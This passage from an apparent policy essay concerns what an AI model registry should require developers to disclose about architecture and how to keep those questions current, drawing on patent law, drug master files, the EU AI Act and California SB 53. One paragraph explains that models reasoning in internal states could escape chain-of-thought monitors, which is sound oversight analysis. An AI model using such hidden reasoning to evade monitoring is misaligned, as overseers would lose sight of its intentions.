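| Predictability of the field | A method that works in a small model may disappoint in a large one | Safe |
| Breadth of the claim | The line covers many methods, including some that won't work well | Safe |

Courts weigh the factors together, so a five-to-three split does not decide the outcome. The last factor also needs adapting, because a patent has claims that define what the reader must be able to make, and a registry entry has none. The drafter would have to say whether the aim is to prevent copying of DeepSeek's exact method or of any method that saves as much memory.

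*Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) suggests that a developer can disclose what a component does without giving away how to build it. Amgen had patented a whole class of cholesterol-lowering antibodies, defined by their ability to bind to a certain protein and block it. It gave the exact structures of 26 antibodies and two methods for finding others. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the methods amounted to "little more than two research assignments", although it accepted that a patent can leave readers a reasonable amount of experimentation. A competitor that knows only what latent attention does would also have to do research to work out how to build it.

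Software cases suggest the opposite. In *Fonar v. General Electric* (1997), a dispute about medical scanners, the Federal Circuit reasoned that writing code is normally routine once an engineer knows what the program has to do. By that standard, even a one-line description of a router might reveal too much. Predictability may reconcile the two decisions, since a small change can ruin an antibody, but a competent programmer can usually make a program do what its specification requires.

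A neural network is somewhere in between. An engineer can write code for a new kind of attention and quickly see that it runs, but only training shows whether the model is any good. The rule should therefore refer to matching the feature's performance, not just to building something that works. With that wording, the line on latent attention would probably pass, but V3's full configuration, published with its code, would not.

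The "undue experimentation" test has been slow to apply. Amgen sued in 2014, and two juries largely took its side before a judge, the Federal Circuit and the Supreme Court ruled against it. Each side had expert witnesses, but an official reviewing a few lines of text would have none. It makes more sense to keep the test for disputes and give officials a simple list of what to accept. Patent law also gives inventors a temporary monopoly in return for teaching the public, and they can choose secrecy instead. A compulsory registry would offer developers neither that choice nor any reward for revealing too much.

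### Recipes that only the regulator reads

Drug companies often buy ingredients from other companies, which may want to keep their manufacturing methods secret from customers. US rules let these suppliers send the details to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a drug master file. A drug company can then rely on the file without the supplier having to disclose the details to it.

The supplier gives the drug company a letter of authorisation, and the drug company cites the file in its own application. The FDA normally reviews a file only when an application relies on it, and it never approves the file itself. If the FDA finds a fault, it sends the details to the supplier and tells the drug company only that there is a problem. The supplier must tell its customers when it changes the file's contents.

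European rules divide the file into two parts. The drug company sees the open part, which contains enough information for the company to take responsibility for the medicine. Only the regulator sees the restricted part, which contains the detailed manufacturing process.

Competing companies use this system every day. Its best-known failure involved valsartan, a blood-pressure drug. In 2018 regulators found a probable carcinogen in valsartan from the Chinese supplier Zhejiang Huahai, which had changed its manufacturing process several years earlier. The supplier was entitled to keep that process from its customers, so they could not easily have spotted the danger. A confidential file lets officials see the recipe, but they still have to know what to look for, and the FDA said that regulators had not fully understood how the substance could form.

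For a model, the equivalent is a confidential annex. If V3 were a closed model, DeepSeek could divide its description like this:

| Part of the design | Entry | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Compressed record of keys and values | 512 numbers per token, plus 64 for position |
| Layers | 61, of which 58 have experts | Width of 7,168; 128 attention heads |
| Experts | The router picks 5 to 10 of 200 to 300 | 8 of 256, each with an inner width of 2,048 |
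| Balancing | Adjusts a bias for each expert | An adjustment of 0.001 for most of training |

A downstream provider that had to register its own product could cite the annex by number. The regulator could check that the product matched the registered design and tell the provider only whether it had found a problem. The FDA reads most files only when it needs them. An AI regulator could go further and leave the annex with the developer until an official asks to inspect it, as the EU does with its form.

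The FDA can test a pill against purity standards, but no comparable standard requires a model to have 256 experts instead of 384. Officials would open the annex mainly to check that the entry is true or to investigate a particular problem, which is another reason not to collect annexes in bulk.

### Wording for an architecture field

A drafter could combine these devices in a short clause:

> The developer shall describe the structure of each departure from a standard design as specifically as practicable, not only its trade name or purpose. It shall state the number of layers of each kind. It may withhold other dimensions and settings, but shall give prescribed ranges for those the regulator lists and keep the exact values in an annex open to inspection. It may use a broader term for a feature if a specific description would let a skilled engineer match the feature's performance without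 undue experimentation. The regulator shall accept or reject a proposed term within 30 days.

McKernon and colleagues' two limits conflict when any accurate name would give the idea away. The fourth sentence deals with this case by letting the developer write "a non-standard attention layer" and put the informative name in the annex. An expert reading the entry could no longer distinguish the model from every similar one, but would know which part of the design to ask about.

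## How quickly the required contents go out of date, and how to review them

McKernon and colleagues published their list of architecture questions in September 2024, the same month OpenAI previewed o1. They end the list by calling for "periodic reviews of architectural disclosure requirements", but don't specify how often to hold reviews, who should conduct them or what would justify a change. Model designs from the next two years show how much these details matter.

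### What the 2024 questions miss

The simplest gap in the proposal concerns models that mix attention with state-space layers such as Mamba. Soule and Bergmann, in *IBM Granite 4.0*, explain why IBM built such hybrids in 2025. When a text doubles in length, a transformer needs four times as many calculations, while a Mamba layer needs only twice as many and no extra memory. The proposal asks for the number of layers and their types, but not how many there are of each type. A developer could therefore report "40 layers, attention and Mamba-2" without revealing whether 4 or 36 of them use attention. IBM's ratio of nine Mamba-2 layers to one attention layer implies 4.

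Sparse attention has spread further. A sparse layer runs a low-compute scoring step, then reads only the highest-scoring earlier tokens, such as 2,048 out of 128,000. DeepSeek released its first model with this feature in September 2025. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) lists five other families of open-weight models that have since adopted a version of it, including Z.ai's GLM in February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen in August and Moonshot's Kimi in October.

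The proposal's headings put both sparse and ordinary attention under "attention layers". In late 2025 a developer would have had to report sparse attention as a departure from standard architectures. A year later the developer could reasonably have considered sparse attention standard and left it out, so the regulator would have learned less about it as it became more common.

Repeated passes through the same layers make the layer count itself ambiguous. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, released Huginn, an open model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two layers at the start, two at the end, and four in the middle that each token can go through many times. With 32 passes, a token goes through

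2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

A developer could truthfully say that Huginn has 8 layers or 132, because the model runs some of its layers repeatedly. At the 132-layer setting, it does about as much computing per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters, so an official who judged it by its parameter count would underestimate that computing by a factor of about 14.

Huginn uses the extra passes to work on a problem internally, whereas DeepSeek-R1 writes its reasoning out as text. In 2024, researchers at Meta had tried another method, which fed a model's internal numbers back into it in place of a written word. Huginn and the Meta work were both research projects, and Huginn is far smaller than V3. Developers of closed models could be using either method without announcing it, and the 2024 list would require them to report it only if they considered it a significant innovation.

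Some models also change after release. *Titans* (2024), a paper by researchers at Google, describes another research design, a memory module whose weights keep adjusting while the model reads. More ordinary changes have reached customers. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it was training its autocomplete model on users' reactions and releasing new versions throughout the day. The proposal's question about external memory covers neither case, because the changes are in the weights. If Cursor confirmed an entry twice a year, the description of the architecture could still be accurate after the model had changed hundreds of times.

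Finally, one product can contain several models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them for each request. IBM likewise recommends cheaper models that don't reason at length for some tasks, such as following instructions. A registry with one entry per model would describe GPT-5's two models but omit the router that determines which one a customer gets.

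Developers already have trouble fitting new features into old headings. DeepSeek's model card for *DeepSeek-V4* lists three levels of reasoning effort under "Modalities", next to "Text", presumably because the card has no better place for them.

Rewriting the form around the newest design would be a mistake, though. After Granite 4.0, IBM returned to an older design and built all three sizes of Granite 4.1 as ordinary transformers. IntuitionLabs' *IBM Granite 4.2* (2026) reports that the next generation, released on August 25, 2026, kept that design. A regulator that had replaced its questions about attention with questions about state-space layers would have had to change them back within a year.

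IBM's experience also raises doubts about how much the design change mattered. Soule and Bergmann attribute most of Granite 4.0's accuracy gains to better training and data, and credit the hybrid design mainly with efficiency. They note that the one 4.0 model with a conventional design also clearly beat its larger predecessor.

### Should every question bear on risk?

A disclosure rule could keep its list short by including only questions whose answers could change how officials deal with a risk. This test is stricter than McKernon and colleagues' principle that a registry should collect only what its purposes require, because those purposes include general monitoring of the technology.

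The best example of a question that passes is whether a model can reason at length without writing anything down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) argues that models which reason in written text give developers an unusual safety opportunity, because people or other programs can check the text for signs of harmful intentions. The opportunity is fragile because a model that reasoned in internal states could leave little to read, and the paper urges developers to consider this when they choose a design. An official who learned that a model could reason this way would know not to rely on that kind of monitoring.

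The table applies the same test to the other features. The last column is a judgement.

| Feature | Question to add | Does the answer bear on risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mixed with state-space layers | How many layers of each kind? | Little; it mainly affects memory and cost |
| Sparse attention | Which layers read only part of the text? | Possibly; officials might want more tests on long texts |
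| Repeated passes | How many times can a token go through each layer? | Some; the model's size understates its computing |
| Reasoning in internal states | Can the model reason at length without writing it out? | Yes; monitors that read text could miss it |
| Memory or weights that change | What can change after release, and how often? | Yes; earlier safety tests may no longer apply |
| Several models in one product | Which models can answer a request? | Yes; a test of one does not cover the others |

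Three of these six questions clearly pass, and a developer can answer those three without revealing its settings. The questions about changing weights and about several models are arguably not about architecture, so a drafter might put them elsewhere in the entry.

One objection is that nobody knows in advance which features will matter. For example, a drafter working in early 2024 would have had little reason to ask whether a model reasons in readable text, because the first major models trained to reason at length had not yet come out.

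Sparse attention may be another case. Developers adopted it to save money, and DeepSeek reported that it cut the cost of handling long texts by more than half with comparable performance. Ding has since proved that it can also limit what a model can do. In the task Ding studied, a model must combine information from all over a text to work out an address, then look up what is stored there, much as a programmer traces a fault through many files and then opens the function responsible. A transformer with two layers of full attention can do this perfectly, but a sparse one with few layers does hardly better than guessing if it reads too few tokens at a time, even when information from every token could in principle reach the answer.

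Ding suggests that this limit helps explain why open-weight models have fallen further behind closed ones, from about three months in October 2025 to about six in late 2026. The theorem doesn't establish that. By Ding's own calculations, a sparse model can do the task perfectly if

(tokens read per layer)^(layers − 1) ≥ entries to search.

With 2,048 tokens per layer, three layers are enough for about 4.2 million entries, and V4-Pro has 61 layers. Training might fail to find the solution, but the proof does not show that it would. Ding also accepts that differences in computing and training contribute to the gap. The paper is therefore weak evidence that sparse attention has limited what models can do, but it shows how a feature that seemed to affect only efficiency can later raise questions about ability.

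The objection justifies keeping a general question about unusual features, which developers can answer in a sentence or two, but not adding a specific question about every feature that might one day matter. By that reasoning, the rule would eventually cover the whole configuration.

### Updating an entry and changing the rule

A developer's answers can go out of date while the questions are still useful. When IBM moved from hybrids to ordinary transformers, a disclosure rule would have required it to describe the new models, but the regulator would not have needed a new form. The rule needs changing only when officials can no longer learn what they need from truthful answers to the existing questions, as with Huginn's layer count.

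Existing laws cover updates to the entries much more thoroughly than updates to the questions. *Article 53* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to keep their documentation up to date. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that follow the Code of Practice must record any material change and keep the documents for at least ten years after the model's release. California requires a new report for each new or substantially modified model.

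Changing the questions also creates a problem for old entries. If developers answer a new question only for new models, officials can't compare those with models already in use, but if they have to answer it for every model they have ever registered, the work grows with each revision. A sensible compromise is to add the question to the next twice-yearly check, only for models still in service. The regulator should also keep most questions unchanged between versions, since the Transparency Index became hard to compare across years after most of its indicators were rewritten.

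### Ways to keep the questions current

A fixed interval is the easiest schedule to write into law, and it stops officials from putting off a review indefinitely. But designs can come and go between reviews. Suppose a registry had opened in September 2024 and reviewed its questions every September. The 2025 review would have come just before the release of IBM's Granite 4.0 and in the same month as DeepSeek's first sparse model. By the 2026 review, IBM had returned to ordinary transformers and at least four of Ding's six families had sparse attention. A two-year schedule would have done no better, because its first review would also have fallen in September 2026.

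A trigger can lead to a faster review. The regulator could start one when a second developer reports a feature that the form doesn't cover. For sparse attention, GLM-5 would have triggered a review in February 2026, five months after DeepSeek's release. But a trigger works only if developers describe the feature clearly and officials can recognise it under two names.

Under the Code of Practice, developers of the most powerful models must write safety frameworks and reassess them at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a material change in risk. A disclosure rule could combine scheduled and event-triggered reviews of its architecture questions in the same way.

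Under an expiry rule, each question would lapse after, say, three years unless officials could point to a decision that the answers had informed. Chemical companies' secrecy claims also expire, but in that case the companies lose a right to withhold information. Expiry is the only method that reliably removes questions, but it could also remove a useful one because the agency was short of staff or because developers lobbied for delay until the deadline passed. A safer version would require the regulator to publish its reasons for keeping each question, and would leave the question in force until it does.

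The open question about "departures from standard architectures" is the best protection against unforeseen features because it needs no revision to cover a new design. But what counts as standard changes over time. A regulator could therefore publish a short reference design, such as a plain transformer with full attention, fixed layers and written reasoning, and ask developers to describe how their models differ from it. Developers would then keep reporting sparse attention however common it became. Once nearly every entry listed the same departure, officials could replace its description with a tick box to save everyone work.

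A rule can use more than one of these methods. Officials can learn about new features from the open question, consider them when a trigger is met, and use a yearly review to find what the trigger missed and remove questions that nobody uses.

### What existing laws allow

| Mechanism | What it can change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(6) of the AI Act | The contents of Annexes XI and XII | Whenever the Commission chooses |
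| Review of the Code of Practice | The Code, including the documentation form | At least every two years |
| SB 53 recommendations | Three definitions of who and what the law covers | Yearly, with the first due by January 1, 2027 |

The Commission has the strongest of these powers. Article 53(6) lets it amend both annexes "in light of evolving technological developments" without a new law. It must first consult experts named by each member state, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three (Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XI*). Either can also revoke the power. *Article 97* grants the power for five years from August 1, 2024 and renews it automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

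But the Commission doesn't have to use its power to amend the annexes, and it has no deadline for doing so. The Act is firmer about the computing threshold for models with systemic risk. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces the rule that the Commission "shall" amend that threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

The annexes also need less revision than the form. Their wording, "the architecture and number of parameters", is general enough to cover a hybrid or a looped model. The form, which is part of the Code, gives "a transformer architecture" as an example of an adequate answer, and that example has become dated. The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may update it in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the rules. The Code came out on July 10, 2025, so the first review is due by July 2027.

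A revised Code would not automatically bind the companies that signed the old one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they will be invited to sign the new text and can withdraw at any time. A company that withdrew would still have to satisfy the annexes, but it could argue that a vaguer description was enough. This gives developers some bargaining power over the form. The think tank interface lists "creating updating mechanisms for the code" among the tasks on which the Code's success depends (*From Code to Compliance*).

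California's review is more frequent and much narrower. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, shows that the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year how to define "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department doesn't have to consider whether developers should report anything new, and only the legislature can act on its advice. According to the California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis, proposed amendments to that earlier bill would have let a new state agency itself update the definition of a covered model from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis.

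A registry law should let the agency change technical questions within limits that the legislature sets. Legislators can revise a list themselves, as the European Parliament and Council did in July 2026 when they amended the AI Act's prohibited practices, which the Act requires the Commission to keep under review. They acted partly because AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images had become widespread. Those images were seriously harming identifiable people, and a badly worded question about layers is unlikely to get the same attention.

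### Who should carry out a review

Developers know most about new designs and have the strongest reasons to keep questions about them vague. A large developer might also favour questions that cost its smaller rivals more to answer, which is the danger Perault describes. Reviewers therefore need developers' knowledge but should not let them control the result.

The drafting of the Code is a reasonable model for these reviews. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the work, and they considered over 1,600 written submissions. More than 1,400 people from industry, universities, civil society and elsewhere took part. Companies could argue their case, but they did not write the text. A process that large would be excessive for a few questions about architecture, and too slow to repeat every year.

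The body that has met regularly since then, the Signatory Taskforce, is chaired by the AI Office and made up of companies that have signed the Code and chosen to join, as most signatories have (BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*). The office announced it on February 2, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026)). Its purpose is to help companies apply the Code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on July 17, it discussed the chapters on safety and copyright (CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026)). The Taskforce would be useful for checking whether engineers understand a question, but it would be poorly suited to deciding whether the question should be asked.

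A small panel would probably be enough to review the architecture requirements. It should include officials who read the entries, since they know which answers they have used. It also needs academic engineers, someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, and a downstream provider. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to take account of the open-source community as well as academics, industry and government. Open-weight developers would be especially useful witnesses because they can discuss their designs in detail without revealing secrets.

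Developers of closed models should give evidence to the panel but not vote. Members should declare any shares or recent employment in AI companies, which will exclude some of the best-qualified people. The panel should publish the submissions it receives, except for trade secrets, and its reasons for each change. Anyone proposing a new question would have to name the decision it would inform, and a developer asking to remove one would have to explain the burden of answering it.

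Outside members would not normally see confidential entries, so they could struggle to tell which features are spreading. The regulator could give them a count, such as "seven of 20 registered models have sparse attention", without naming the companies. Similarly, from 2027 California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report that combines the safety incidents it has reviewed and leaves out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets.
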